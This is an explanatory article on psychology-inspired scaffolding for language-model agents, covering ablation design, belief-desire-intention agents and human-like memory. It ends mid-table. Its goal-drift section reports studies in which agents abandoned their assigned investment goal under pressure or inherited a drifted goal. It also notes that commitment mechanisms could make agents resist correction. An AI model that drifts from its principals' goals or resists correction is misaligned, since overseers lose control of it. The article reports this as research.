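# Psychology-inspired scaffolding in language model agents and what ablations show

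## What is psychology-inspired scaffolding, and what can an ablation show?

Psychology-inspired scaffolding is a way of building AI agents from parts whose names, and sometimes designs, come from theories of the mind. A developer might give a language model a store of "episodic memories", a list of "beliefs" and "intentions", a step in which it "reflects" on its mistakes, or a written description of its own character. Most developers do this to make agents more capable. Some researchers also expect it to make agents better aligned, meaning that they more reliably do what their developers and users intend and avoid harm. Much of the evidence comes from ablations, experiments that remove or disable one part of an agent to see what changes.

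### From a language model to an agent

A language model takes in text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Repeatedly sampling a token and appending it to the text produces a passage. *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (Sumers, Yao and colleagues, 2023) calls language models stateless because they keep nothing from one call to the next.

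An agent is a model that acts on an environment in a loop. An ordinary program sends the model a prompt, reads an action from the reply, carries it out, adds the result to the next prompt and calls the model again. The scaffold is this program, including its prompts, memory, tools and control loop. A component is one separable part of a scaffold.

Suppose a user asks an agent to move a project meeting to a time next week when Ana, Ben and Chloe can all attend. A bare loop has an instruction and two tools, one that reads a calendar and one that moves a meeting. In its first three calls, the model asks for the three calendars, and the program pastes each one into the prompt. In the fourth, it picks Friday at 10, but the booking system rejects this because no room is free. In the fifth, it successfully moves the meeting to Friday at 11, and in the sixth it tells the user. But Ben does not work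 on Fridays and never marks this in his calendar. The program then discards everything, so the agent can repeat the mistake next month.

A more elaborate scaffold first searches a file of past records, finds that Ben turned down two Friday meetings, and adds that to the prompt (memory). It then has the model write a plan: read the calendars, avoid Friday, pick a slot, move the meeting (planning). The model reads the calendars and tries Tuesday at 2, but the booking fails because no room is free. The scaffold prompts the model to explain what went wrong and saves the answer, "check the room's calendar first", for later tasks (reflection). The model then reads the room's calendar, books Tuesday at 3 and reports back.

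The result is better, but it required nine calls instead of six, longer prompts, and a fact about Ben that the bare loop wasn't given. If the user had typed "not Fridays" into the request, the bare loop would probably have done just as well.

Real scaffolds vary at least this much. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a study of the source code of coding agents, compares Aider, which offers the model no tools, with SWE-agent, which offers 35. Some scaffolds pass the model its whole history, and others condense it. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) found that changing the scaffold alone moved one model's accuracy by as much as 28 percentage points on GAIA, a set of test questions for general-purpose assistants.

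### Where the parts came from

Borrowing from psychology is older than language models. In the 1970s, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon modelled human problem solving with production systems, sets of rules that each pair a condition with an action. In one of their examples, a thermostat turns on the furnace if the temperature is below 70 degrees and the furnace is off. Cognitive architectures grew out of this work, adding perception, long-term memory and a procedure for choosing among the rules that apply.

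Soar, a cognitive architecture from the 1980s, holds the current situation in working memory. Its long-term memory has separate stores for rules of action, facts and records of its own past behaviour. In each cycle, Soar checks its rules against working memory, ranks the possible actions and carries out the best one. If no action wins, it sets up a subproblem, solves it and saves the solution as a new rule so that it doesn't have to repeat the search. ACT-R, another long-lived architecture, gives each stored memory an activation level. *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents* (Fan and Lan, 2026) explains that this level determines whether and how quickly ACT-R can retrieve the memory, while a learned utility score helps it choose among applicable rules.

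Belief-desire-intention (BDI) software is based more on a philosophical account of planning than on experimental psychology. A BDI agent updates its beliefs from what it observes, derives options from its desires, and commits to some of those options as intentions. It keeps each intention until a specified condition holds, for instance that the goal has become impossible.

According to Sumers and colleagues, cognitive architectures lost ground in AI because they worked only in domains that logical predicates could describe and needed many hand-written rules. Language models ease both problems because they accept arbitrary text and learn their "rules" from training data. Sumers and colleagues therefore treat a language model as a probabilistic production system that rewrites a prompt X as X followed by a continuation Y.

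Many agents followed. ReAct, from late 2022, alternated written reasoning with actions. In 2023, Reflexion had a model write notes on its failed attempts, Voyager built up a library of reusable skills in the game Minecraft, and Generative Agents gave the characters in a sandbox game a record of events from which they drew reflections and daily plans. Each project used its own terms. "Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents" (CoALA), by Sumers and colleagues, proposed a common vocabulary that describes an agent by its memories, its actions and its decision cycle. Its four kinds of memory closely follow Soar's. External actions interact with the outside world, while internal actions retrieve from memory, reason over it or write to it. In each cycle the agent proposes possible actions, may evaluate and select among them, and executes one.

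| Memory in CoALA | What it holds | In the meeting example |
|---|---|---|
| Working | Information for the current decision cycle, from which the scaffold assembles prompts | The request, the plan and the calendars |
| Episodic | Experience from earlier cycles | Ben turned down two Friday meetings |
| Semantic | Knowledge about the world and the agent itself | Ben does not work on Fridays |
| Procedural | The model's weights and the agent's code | How to call the booking tool |

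Under this scheme, ReAct has no writable long-term memory, Voyager writes to procedural memory, and Generative Agents write to episodic and semantic memory.

CoALA classifies components but does not test them, and the boundaries between its categories are unclear. Sumers and colleagues classify Reflexion's notes as semantic memory, whereas *Procedural Graphs* (2026) places Reflexion under episodic memory. *The Missing Knowledge Layer in Cognitive Architectures for AI Agents* (2026) calls CoALA the standard reference on agent memory, but objects that it names semantic and episodic memory without giving them different rules for updating and forgetting. On this view, a fact should remain until newer evidence replaces it, while the record of a correction should fade unless the agent turns it into a lasting habit.

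### Reading an ablation

Newell also brought the word "ablation" into AI, in a 1974 tutorial on speech recognition. He took it from biology, where it means removing part of an organism. His reason, which still holds, was that engineers may know how they built each component but not how much it contributes to the whole.

A leave-one-out ablation removes one component from the full system, while an add-one test adds one component to the baseline. A factorial ablation runs every combination of components. These tests can lead to different conclusions, as the following invented success rates for two agents show.

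| Scaffold (invented numbers) | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Bare loop | 40% | 40% |
| Memory only | 55% | 40% |
| Reflection only | 55% | 40% |
| Memory and reflection | 56% | 60% |

In agent A, memory and reflection do the same job, so either can make up for the loss of the other. Removing one from the full system lowers the score by only 1 point, but removing both lowers it by 16, and adding memory alone to the bare loop raises it by 15. A researcher who ran only the single removals would wrongly conclude that both components are nearly useless. In agent B, each component helps only when the other is present, so adding either one alone to the bare loop gains nothing, and removing either one from the full system lowers the score by 20 points.

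The interaction, which is calculated from all four cells, is the effect of memory with reflection minus its effect without reflection. It is 1 − 15 = −14 points for agent A and 20 − 0 = +20 points for agent B. Averages can hide this difference. Averaged over the two reflection conditions, memory's effect looks similar in both agents, at 8 points in agent A and 10 in agent B.

Many papers add components cumulatively, so the order also affects how much credit each one receives. In agent A, whichever component is added first is credited with 15 points, and the other with 1.

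Some experiments both remove components one at a time and test each one alone. *Which Mathematical Context Supports Target-Aligned Conjecture Generation?* (2026) had a model generate conjectures for 61 theorems using all six kinds of background information, with each kind missing, and with each kind alone, for a total of 13 conditions and 793 conjectures. The removals estimate what a component contributes when the context is already rich, and the single-component conditions estimate how informative it is by itself. Neither tests intermediate combinations, where a component's effect can reverse. Liu (2026), in *More Is Not Always Better*, ran all 32 combinations of five prompt components and found that one component lowered the score in a small scaffold and raised it in a larger one.

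Each component added to a factorial ablation doubles the number of combinations to run. A fractional design runs only a chosen subset. *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* (2026), which studies agents that write input files for a geoscience simulator, tested eight of the 16 combinations of four components. These were enough to separate each component's average effect from the pairwise interactions, but not to separate all the interactions from one another. On the validation tasks, retrieval lowered the score by 0.037 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the other three components had average effects within about 0.01 of zero.

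### What else changes when a component goes in

Switching a component on usually changes several things besides the one it is named after. The remedy is often a matched control, which is a comparison condition that has the same length, number of calls or compute as the component but lacks its psychological content.

The most obvious problem is that planning and reflection add model calls. These give the model more attempts at a task, and a plain agent with more attempts might also improve. *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?* (2026) therefore includes a web agent with no added modules but a longer limit of 15 steps. The token budgets match only approximately because a web task's token use can't be fixed in advance. The plain agent usually stayed within the budget of the agents with modules but occasionally went slightly over.

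A hard cap on calls is a simpler control, but it can leave one side with too few calls to work properly. *LLM-IDEA* (2026) compared a "Council" of five agents with a single agent at working out hidden physical laws by experiment. A cap of 15 calls left each Council member about three, too few to finish one deliberation, and the experimenters had decided beforehand not to draw conclusions about architecture from a tie at that level. At 40 calls, three of the eight Council runs got through only one layer of the problem in sequence, whereas all eight had got through three layers when the two sides were given equal time instead. At a cap of 130 calls, four of the single-agent runs hit a spending limit before they reached the cap. A result can depend on whether the researchers equalize calls, time or cost.

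Adding text to a prompt may change a model's behaviour whatever the text contains, so a control should put irrelevant text in the same position. *VibeMemBench* (2026), a test of memory for coding agents, replaced useful records of past work with a passage about a mother who cooks dumplings and a cat asleep on a sofa. The three models' success rates were 3.4, 0.7 and 0.7 points lower than with no memory, differences small enough to be noise. The mere presence of text therefore did not produce the gains that came from real records. However, the passage did not match those records in length, which weakens the control.

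A scaffold's access to the right answer is easier to overlook. A reflection step often runs only after a test or grader has reported a failure. That report is external feedback, meaning information about success or failure from outside the model, and it is valuable even if the model writes no reflection. A fair comparison gives the plain agent the same feedback and lets it try again. *COUNTERMEM* (2026) applies this idea to memory. It compares a new memory system with an existing one, ReasoningBank, on equal token budgets, and includes a version of ReasoningBank that also receives checked outcomes. The new system still averaged 10.4 points more, so checked outcomes alone do not explain its lead. The equal budget covers only the tokens spent running tasks, not any training beforehand.

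Then there is chance. Language models give different outputs on different runs, and many ablations rest on only a few. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) offers a rule of thumb for paired runs, in which both conditions share the same tasks and random seeds:

n ≈ 8 / (Δ/s)²

Here Δ is the smallest difference worth detecting and s is the standard deviation of the differences between pairs. That many pairs give an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference of size Δ at the usual 5 percent significance level. Detecting a difference of 5 points when s is 10 takes about 32 pairs. The simulator experiment had three runs per combination. On its harder tasks, the bare agent's scores varied far more from run to run than those of the other scaffolds, largely because one run produced an unreadable file and scored zero.

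A sample large enough to show that components matter may still be too small to rank them. *YouRA* (2026) reports ablations of an autonomous research agent over 30 matched comparisons. Removing any one of four components, including reflection, caused a statistically significant drop in score, but the four drops were statistically indistinguishable from one another.

The opposite mistake is to read a non-significant difference as proof that a component does nothing. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* recommends choosing a margin in advance, say 2 points, and claiming equivalence only if the whole 95 percent confidence interval lies within that margin.

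A weak baseline can make almost any component look good. This can be avoided by tuning the plain agent with the same effort, or by swapping the component for a simple off-the-shelf alternative. *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (2026) compares a team of agents with a single agent on value-added tax questions. Giving the single agent a longer role description, a scratchpad and three worked examples barely helped, and it stayed 6.5 points behind. With only 40 cases, the researchers still could not rule out prompt budget as the explanation, and a preregistered rule required them to report that.

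The last confound is the label itself. Fan and Lan point out that "memory" may refer to a saved checkpoint, an event log, a searchable store, the active prompt or a library of skills. In *MAPLE*, Piskala (2026) argues that developers use the word for three separate functions: storing information, learning from it and adapting to a user. Piskala's main result, a 14.6 percent improvement in personalization over an agent with no stored state, measures all three together. To find out which one matters, a researcher has to split the component and remove or replace one mechanism at a time. Even this can fail if the mechanisms overlap. In the simulator experiment, two nominally separate components ran the same check on the agent's files, one when the agent asked for it and the other whenever the agent tried to finish.

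### Three separate questions

Removing a component tests whether it helps, but testing whether its psychological content causes the help requires replacing it with a matched control. Task scores can't establish the component's fidelity to the theory cited for it. That requires comparing the mechanism in the code with the mechanism in the theory.

*Can an LLM dream?* (2026) reports that rewriting an agent's memory improved recall, but that a dream-like rewrite helped less than an accurate one. The paper tests an idea from the overfitted brain hypothesis, which holds that the strangeness of dreams stops the brain from fitting itself too closely to everyday experience. The agent, which had a text memory of limited size, recalled 14 percent of what the test asked for without any rewriting and 76 percent with a plain, accurate rewrite. With a dream-like rewrite that corrupted details in 40 percent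 of the conversation turns, recall was 60 percent. Corrupting the same share of turns with random text made no measurable difference compared with the accurate rewrite.

A paper that compared the dream-like rewrite only with no rewrite could have reported a 46-point gain from artificial dreaming. The dream-like rewrite did improve recall, but the accurate rewrite improved it more, so making the rewrite dream-like reduced recall. These results don't refute the hypothesis about brains, which concerns how well they generalize to new situations, not how much detail they retain.

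A component can also be useful without working much like the psychological mechanism it is named after. The agent in *Building Cooperative Embodied Agents Modularly with Large Language Models* (2023) has an "episodic memory" that keeps only its most recent actions and messages. That may be enough for the job, but many programmers would call it a log, and it has little in common with a person's recollection of particular past events. Fan and Lan grade such correspondences by how deeply a system implements the original mechanism, from a shared label up to a control rule that changes with experience. A high grade would not make a component useful. For example, an agent whose memories faded as they do in ACT-R might lose the record of Ben's Fridays before the next request to move a meeting.

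## Does a belief, desire and intention structure help an agent?

The belief-desire-intention (BDI) design is meant to keep an agent working on what it has decided to do until the job is finished or hopeless. Several projects have combined BDI with a language model, but most show only that the combination runs. The few published ablations mostly remove a store of beliefs or a stored plan. None of those described below compares a complete BDI agent with the same model following an ordinary plan.

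### Intentions as commitments

The philosopher Michael Bratman developed the underlying theory in the 1980s to explain how people with limited time decide what to do. Desires can conflict and don't settle what a person will do, but an intention settles that question, raises a narrower one about how to do it, and rules out options that conflict with it. For example, someone who intends to take the train to Leeds on Friday doesn't keep reconsidering whether to drive. She looks for a suitable train and turns down a lunch that would make her miss it, though she would think again if the train drivers went on strike. *The Belief-Desire-Intention Ontology for modelling mental reality and agency* (Zuppiroli, Longo and colleagues, 2025) explains that Bratman also held that intentions directly cause actions.

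In the 1990s Anand Rao and Michael Georgeff turned the idea of beliefs, desires and intentions into a formal logic and a practical software design, building on an earlier program called the Procedural Reasoning System. They simplified a good deal in the practical version, where beliefs are plain facts about the current state of the world, with no "if" or "or".

Agiollo and Omicini (2025), in *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents*, describe the standard loop. Applied to the earlier example of moving a project meeting, it runs as follows:

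1. The agent updates its beliefs. It reads the calendars, learns that Ana, Ben and Chloe are all free on Tuesday at 3 and Thursday at 2, and checks this against what it already believes.
2. It generates options from its beliefs and current intentions. Both slots are options, and at this stage options may conflict.
3. It filters the options into intentions, which must be consistent with one another. It adopts Tuesday and sets Thursday aside.
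4. It acts, starting with the first step of a plan for booking Tuesday.
5. It checks whether anything has happened that should make it reconsider. If not, it goes on to the next step without comparing Tuesday and Thursday again.

In most BDI programs, a developer writes a library of plans in advance, often in a language such as AgentSpeak. *Generating Plans for Belief-Desire-Intention (BDI) Agents Using Alternating-Time Temporal Logic (ATL)* (2025) describes an AgentSpeak plan as a goal, the conditions under which the plan applies, and a sequence of actions. For the goal "move the meeting", the conditions might be a free slot and a free room, and the actions might be to book the room, change the invitation and tell the user. The engine places the chosen plan in an intention base, which *Reasoning about Agent Programs using ATL-like Logics* (2012) defines as the partly executed plans to which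 the agent has committed. A commitment in a classical agent is therefore an entry in a data structure, which ordinary code executes step by step.

### When to give up

Rao and Georgeff defined three commitment strategies. A blindly committed agent keeps an intention until it believes it has achieved it. A single-minded agent also drops an intention that it believes has become impossible. An open-minded agent keeps an intention only while it remains one of its goals. Suppose the agent intends to get Ana, Ben and Chloe into one meeting next week:

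| What the agent learns | Blind | Single-minded | Open-minded |
|---|---|---|---|
| The booking system has confirmed the meeting | Stops | Stops | Stops |
| Chloe will be on leave all week | Keeps trying | Stops | Stops |
| The user has cancelled the project | Keeps trying | Keeps trying | Stops |

The open-minded agent stops in the second case because it can hold only goals it believes are possible. *Agentic AI and Multiagentic* (2025) mentions another common reason to drop a goal, which is that a more important one takes over.

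All of these strategies depend on the agent's beliefs. If the agent wrongly records that the booking went through, even the blindly committed version stops trying.

How often an agent reconsiders its plan is a separate choice. A bold agent finishes its current plan before reconsidering, while a cautious one reconsiders after every step. In *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents* (1991), Kinny and Georgeff compared the two in a simulated grid world. Bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, because they wasted less time deliberating, and cautious agents did better when it changed quickly. Fan and Lan propose testing persistent intentions with explicit reconsideration in language model agents, but they report no results.

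### Three ways to add a language model

The most conservative approach keeps a classical BDI engine in control of the agent and has it call a language model for particular tasks. NatBDI accepts beliefs and plans in everyday English and uses a language model to judge whether the beliefs satisfy a plan's conditions. ChatBDI uses one as an interface between people and BDI agents, according to *astra-langchain4j* (2026). *astra-langchain4j* adds language model calls to ASTRA, an established agent toolkit. The paper describes experience building such agents, but doesn't measure what BDI adds to them.

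In these systems the engine enforces the commitment. The model can't drop a plan by failing to mention it, because the plan is stored in the intention base. The engine also keeps the lasting record of beliefs that a stateless model lacks. The weak point is where the model passes beliefs to the engine. If the model misreads a message and passes on a false belief, the engine may release the wrong intention even if it applies its rules correctly.

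In other systems, the model fills in the records, while a control loop stores them and decides what happens next. Fan and Lan discuss two such agents with explicit beliefs, goals and plans: a hybrid BDI agent for training child helpline staff and a "self-aware" BDI agent for reasoning tasks. They take the hybrid to show that a model can operate inside such a controller, which is a finding about feasibility. Neither system has a procedure for reconsidering intentions that would work in other domains.

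In these agents, a commitment is enforced only as far as the loop's code enforces it. A field labelled "intention" that contains "book Tuesday at 3" is just text, and the next model call may interpret it differently or ignore it. To enforce the intention, the loop has to compare each proposed action with the record and respond to any mismatch. Fan and Lan give the example of the Cognitive Control Architecture, which keeps a graph of intended actions and sends deviations to an adjudicator. Nowaczyk (2025), in *Architectures for Building Agentic AI*, recommends a similar arrangement in which the model drafts plans, while separate code decides which to adopt, monitors whether their conditions still hold, and limits how often the agent may replan. Nowaczyk argues that this is good design but doesn't test it against an agent without it. Such checks also require an explicit intention, and Agiollo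 and Omicini found in their survey that most systems combining machine learning with BDI leave intentions implicit.

The loosest version has the model work out a belief, a desire and an intention before it acts. *From Blueprint to Reality* (2026), a simulation of social capital, comes close to this. A language model combines each agent's education and social position with events in the current round (belief), adds motives such as family recognition (desire), and derives a course of action (intention). The formula for this step has no rule for keeping or dropping an intention, so an agent sticks to one only if the model stays consistent with its prompt.

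An early experiment gave reason to doubt that a belief, desire and intention structure would help an agent. Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, trained a small model on 10,000 short documents by three types of imaginary author. One type believed one set of facts, another believed a different set, and the third believed both. Of the documents the model then generated, 31 percent fitted the first type, 33 percent fitted the second, and the rest fitted only the third. Andreas concluded that a language model starts with no commitment to any set of beliefs. It infers from the text so far what sort of author is writing, and continues accordingly. On this account, a written intention is one piece of evidence in the prompt, and later text can outweigh it. The experiments on goal drift described below largely support this, although the best recent models are much harder to sway.

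A release rule is also useless if nothing detects that its condition has been met. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miró López-Feliu et al., 2026) tested four language models on 50 planning tasks, ten of them impossible, using six prompting strategies and three agent architectures, none of them BDI. A hidden formal model checked every action. The systems recognised an impossible task in under 10 percent of episodes, though they almost never gave up on a solvable one. A single-minded agent that relied on one of these language models to notice impossibility would therefore behave much like a blindly committed one. The agents that acted step by step also changed the world far more often than they inspected it, which is a poor way to keep beliefs up to date. The models included Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, which is well behind the best current models, so newer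 ones may do better.

### What happens without the BDI parts

The clearest task result concerns beliefs alone. *LAMB* (2026) trains an agent to keep its beliefs about a partly hidden environment in 12 learned tokens, which are vectors that people can't read as sentences. The full agent completed 95.5 percent of 200 household tasks in the text game ALFWorld within 50 actions each, and took 13.9 actions on average. A version retrained without the belief tokens completed 82 percent and took 19.1 actions on average.

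*LAMB* also includes a control that replaced the structured tokens, four "common" and eight "delta", with 12 unstructured ones. Success fell to 51.5 percent, far worse than with no belief tokens at all. Having extra tokens therefore doesn't explain the gain, but a badly organised belief state can evidently do more harm than a missing one. The experiment doesn't test commitment, because the agent has no separate desires or intentions to remove.

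*CitySim* (2025), a simulation of city life, removed modules one at a time and scored how human-like the agents' behaviour was. Removing the belief module lowered scores markedly, especially for daily activities and reactions to events. Removing the needs module caused the largest drop in those two areas. Removing long-term goals had a narrower effect, mostly on dialogue and movement. The belief module stores what an agent has come to expect of particular places, so removing it deletes information as well as structure. A plain list of past visits might have worked equally well.

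*Emergent Relational Order in LLM Agent Societies* (2026) uses BDI as the baseline. It removes three modules that govern relations between agents and keeps the BDI decision logic. The links under study disappeared with every model tested, but two of them run to one of the removed modules, so they could hardly have survived. Both versions have BDI, so comparing them can't show whether BDI helps.

*The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (Arjmandi, 2026) comes closest to testing enforced commitment, though it doesn't use the BDI label. The language model may only submit proposals in a fixed format. A deterministic program controls all the records, compiles a plan from them, and makes the agent consult that plan regardless of what the model is attending to. Arjmandi ran the agent on one ARC-AGI-3 game, with three runs per condition. With the plan store, the agent abandoned its plan on none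 of the measured steps. Without it, the abandonment rate was 100 percent in the two runs where it could be calculated. Extra computation doesn't explain the difference, since the full system used 15 percent as many model calls and 38 percent as many tokens as a bare model.

Arjmandi's measure of abandonment makes this result less striking than it looks. An agent with no plan store has no plan to abandon, so the program compiled the plan that the full system would have followed, without showing it to the agent, and counted the steps on which the agent matched neither the plan's action nor its target. The experiment shows that code can hold an agent to a plan and that the model does something else without that code. It doesn't show a model giving up a goal it had adopted. Pasting the same plan into the prompt at every step would have been a useful control, because it would separate the effect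 of having the plan from the effect of being made to follow it.

Arjmandi also switched off a second component, which keeps each goal linked to the objects it concerns. Removing only that component left abandonment at zero. With both components removed, the agent formed no usable hypotheses in any of four runs, so it could not build a plan. Sticking to the plan brought no measurable success, since no version of the agent completed a level in any of the project's 52 runs.

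### Experiments on goal drift

Commitment should prevent goal drift, an agent's gradual departure from its assigned goal. In *Technical Report*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) put agents in charge of a simulated stock portfolio with a goal such as minimising carbon emissions. The agents then received emails and news stories that pressed them towards a competing goal, such as profit, but contained no orders to change. The drift score is the fall in the share of the budget invested in line with the assigned goal, compared with a run without pressure, so a fall from 80 to 60 percent scores 0.2. Each condition had 20 runs.

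All four models drifted when the prompt only stated the goal. Scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 when the goal was profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 when it was low emissions. Adding a few sentences instructing the agent to treat this as its only goal and ignore the other one reduced drift significantly in every case. To justify its added complexity, a BDI structure would have to reduce drift more than these sentences do.

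A harder version told the agent to pursue profit until the fund reached a certain size, and then return to cutting emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps of pursuing profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet still made no misaligned purchases after 64 steps and more than 90,000 tokens, though it sometimes failed to sell all its old stocks. In BDI terms, the agents that failed here held on to an intention for too long, whereas the agents that gave in to emails dropped one too early. A classical engine could handle the switch with a single condition on the size of the fund, but it would be much harder to write a condition for an instruction such as "read around the subject until you understand it".

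Arike and colleagues also looked for the cause of the drift. When they replaced the temporary phase with filler of the same length, the agent drifted much less in nearly all cases, so distance from the original instruction was not the main problem. When they replaced the agent's earlier replies with random strings, drift increased with the number of such replies. This suggests that models copy the pattern of behaviour in their context, although most of the supporting correlations were not statistically significant.

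Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the pressure test with newer models from 2025, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They scored the portfolio as it stood at each step, so that an agent could recover:

drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (G − M) / T

G is the money in stocks that fit the goal, M is the money in stocks that don't, and T is the total budget. The score is 0 when all the stocks fit the goal and 1 when none do. Over 30 steps, the newer models showed almost no drift, but the older GPT-4o mini did drift.

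The newer models did worse when they took over from an agent that had already drifted. Given 30 steps of GPT-4o mini's history, Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally continued in the wrong direction, while GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini returned to the assigned goal. After a 32-step temporary goal and a similar handover, only GPT-5.1 consistently recovered within ten steps. Most of the others identified the right goal and invested new money accordingly, but kept the old holdings. A stored reminder of the goal would probably do little for an agent that has already identified it. A plan that listed the sale of the old stocks as an unfinished step, combined with code that kept returning to that step, might help more. Menon and colleagues also ran a hospital triage simulation, where the effect of an inherited history depended heavily on the setting.

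Neither study included a BDI agent. Arike and colleagues used simple agents and left more complex designs to future work, while Menon and colleagues varied the models, prompts and histories. Nobody appears to have run a BDI agent in either simulation since. A direct test would compare how much one model drifts with the strong prompt, with a written intention that it sees at every step, and with an intention that code enforces.

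A commitment store would have drawbacks even if it worked. Fan and Lan note the opposite danger of committing too early to a course that is consistent but wrong. Menon and colleagues add that agents which resist drift may also resist correction, so a commitment store that protected a bad or inherited goal would make the agent harder to correct.

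## Does human-like memory help an agent?

Giving an agent access to records of its past often helps a great deal, but summarizing, merging, linking and forgetting those records, as human memory seems to do, has helped much less. In most of the recent comparisons below, a plain search of the unedited records did at least as well as a more elaborate memory system and took far fewer resources to set up. The main exceptions involve small models, tight limits on how much text the model can read, and tasks that call for a general lesson more than a particular fact.

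### Episodic and semantic memory

In 1972, the psychologist Endel Tulving distinguished episodic memory, for particular past events, from semantic memory, for general knowledge. People can have semantic memory of something without episodic memory of it. For instance, someone may know that Ben doesn't work on Fridays without remembering any of the meetings he turned down.

Pink, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position: Episodic Memory is the Missing Piece for Long-Term LLM Agents* that agents which run for months or years need episodic memory. They list five properties it should have. It should last indefinitely, let the agent reason explicitly about its contents, and store something after a single exposure. Each record should concern one specific event and keep its context, such as when, where and why it happened. The table gives their assessment of human memory and of three places where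 an agent can keep information.

| | Lasts | Explicit | One exposure | Particular event | Context |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human episodic memory | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Human semantic memory | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Human working memory | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Text in the agent's prompt | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Searchable store of text | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Unclear | No |
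| Fine-tuned model weights | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |

By these criteria, a prompt resembles working memory and fine-tuned weights resemble semantic memory, but nothing resembles episodic memory. *REMem* (ICLR 2026) also describes the memory of language agents as still mainly semantic. To add episodic memory, Pink and colleagues propose an external store of episodes that the agent gradually trains into its weights. Their position paper doesn't test whether an agent with all five properties would do better. The survey *Learning to Remember* (Han, Yu and colleagues, 2026) is more cautious and uses terms from human memory as a vocabulary for designers, without implying that the software works the same way.

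### How Generative Agents works

*Generative Agents* (Park, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023) describes the best-known agent memory of this kind. The 25 characters that used it ran on GPT-3.5 and lived in Smallville, a small town in a sandbox game.

Each character has a memory stream, which is a list of records in plain English. Most are observations, such as "The refrigerator is empty". A record also carries the time when the scaffold created it and the time when the scaffold last retrieved it. The stream soon outgrows the prompt, so the scaffold scores every record against the current situation and passes on the highest-scoring ones that fit:

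score = recency + importance + relevance

Recency starts at 1 and is multiplied by 0.995 for every game hour since the record was last retrieved. Importance is a rating from 1 to 10 that the language model assigns when the record is new. It rated cleaning a room 2 and asking someone on a date 8. Relevance is the similarity between the embeddings of the record and the situation, where an embedding is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text. The scaffold rescales each score so that the lowest value in the stream becomes 0 and the highest 1, then adds the three with equal weight.

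In this invented example, a character, Maria, has to say what she would give Wolfgang for his birthday, and her memory stream contains only three records. Each cell gives the raw value followed by the rescaled one.

| Record | Hours since retrieval | Recency | Importance | Relevance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maria ate toast | 1 | 0.995 → 1 | 1 → 0 | 0.10 → 0 | 1.00 |
| Maria asked Klaus on a date | 20 | 0.905 → 0.49 | 8 → 1 | 0.15 → 0.07 | 1.56 |
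| Wolfgang described the music he writes | 40 | 0.818 → 0 | 6 → 0.71 | 0.80 → 1 | 1.71 |

The useful record ranks first by a small margin. If the model had rated its importance 4, it would have scored 1.43 and the date would have ranked first. The margin is small partly because of rescaling. Raw recency falls by less than a fifth over 40 hours, but rescaling gives that drop as much weight as the difference between a record on the right subject and one about toast.

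Reflection begins when the importance ratings of recent events add up to more than 150, which happened two or three times a day. The scaffold shows the model the latest 100 records and asks for three high-level questions that those records could answer. It then searches the stream with each question and has the model draw conclusions, citing the records that support them. The conclusions go back into the stream, where later searches and reflections can find them. In one example, a character called Klaus was asked whom he would choose to spend an hour with. Without reflection he picked the neighbour he ran into most often, but with reflection he picked Maria, who shares his interest in research.

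The model plans a character's day by drafting five to eight blocks, splitting these into hours, and splitting the hours into steps of 5 to 15 minutes. Plans also go into the memory stream, and the model can rewrite the rest of the day if an event calls for a reaction. Without a plan, a character might eat lunch at noon, 12:30 and 1, because lunch is a reasonable choice at each of those times.

### The 2023 ablation

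After two game days, Park and colleagues interviewed the characters. Four versions of the scaffold, each with different access to the memory stream, answered the questions, and crowdworkers playing the characters wrote a fifth set of answers. One hundred people then watched a replay of a character's life, could read its memory stream, and ranked the five sets by believability. The researchers converted the rankings into ratings with TrueSkill, a system for ranking players of online games.

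| Condition | Believability rating |
|---|---|
| Observations, plans and reflections | 29.89 |
| Observations and plans | 26.88 |
| Observations only | 25.64 |
| Crowdworkers | 22.95 |
| No access to the stream | 21.21 |

All the differences were statistically significant except the one between the crowdworkers and the version with no access. Access to observations accounted for about half the gap between the best and worst versions of the scaffold (4.4 of 8.7 points), which is unsurprising because a character without them cannot answer a question such as "Who is running for mayor?" Plans added 1.2 points and reflections 3.0, although that split may depend on the order of removal.

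The paper also reports an effect size of eight standard deviations. In TrueSkill, the standard deviation measures uncertainty about a rating, not how much the raters' opinions varied. It shrinks as more comparisons come in, so an effect size measured this way can be large partly because there were many comparisons.

Every version used the memory stream that the full scaffold had built up over the two days, and the versions differed only in which parts of it they could access during the interview. Park and colleagues argue that this makes their estimates conservative, because a character that had never planned or reflected would have behaved less coherently over those two days. No condition removed recency or importance from the retrieval formula, so the experiment can't show whether they improve on searching by relevance alone.

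An agent can be believable without being accurate or succeeding at a task. Isabella, one of the characters, correctly recalled that Sam was running for mayor, but added that he would make an announcement the next day, which nobody had told her. Another character described her neighbour Adam Smith as the author of *Wealth of Nations*. A rater who didn't check the memory stream might find either answer convincing. A high ranking also doesn't show that a memory works like a human one, since human crowdworkers ranked below three of the four software versions.

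Later tests give little support for using recency to judge which memories matter. *AgentMemBench* (2026) compared ways of managing an agent's memory and found that strategies based on recency, summaries or graphs performed much worse than searching a full archive by meaning. It names that kind of search as the key ingredient of long-term memory.

### Six mechanisms from neuroscience

In *Human-Inspired Memory Architecture for LLM Agents*, Kerestecioglu, Robsky and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) went further in copying human memory, building six mechanisms that each have a counterpart in neuroscience or psychology.

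| Mechanism | What the software does | Did the tests isolate it? |
|---|---|---|
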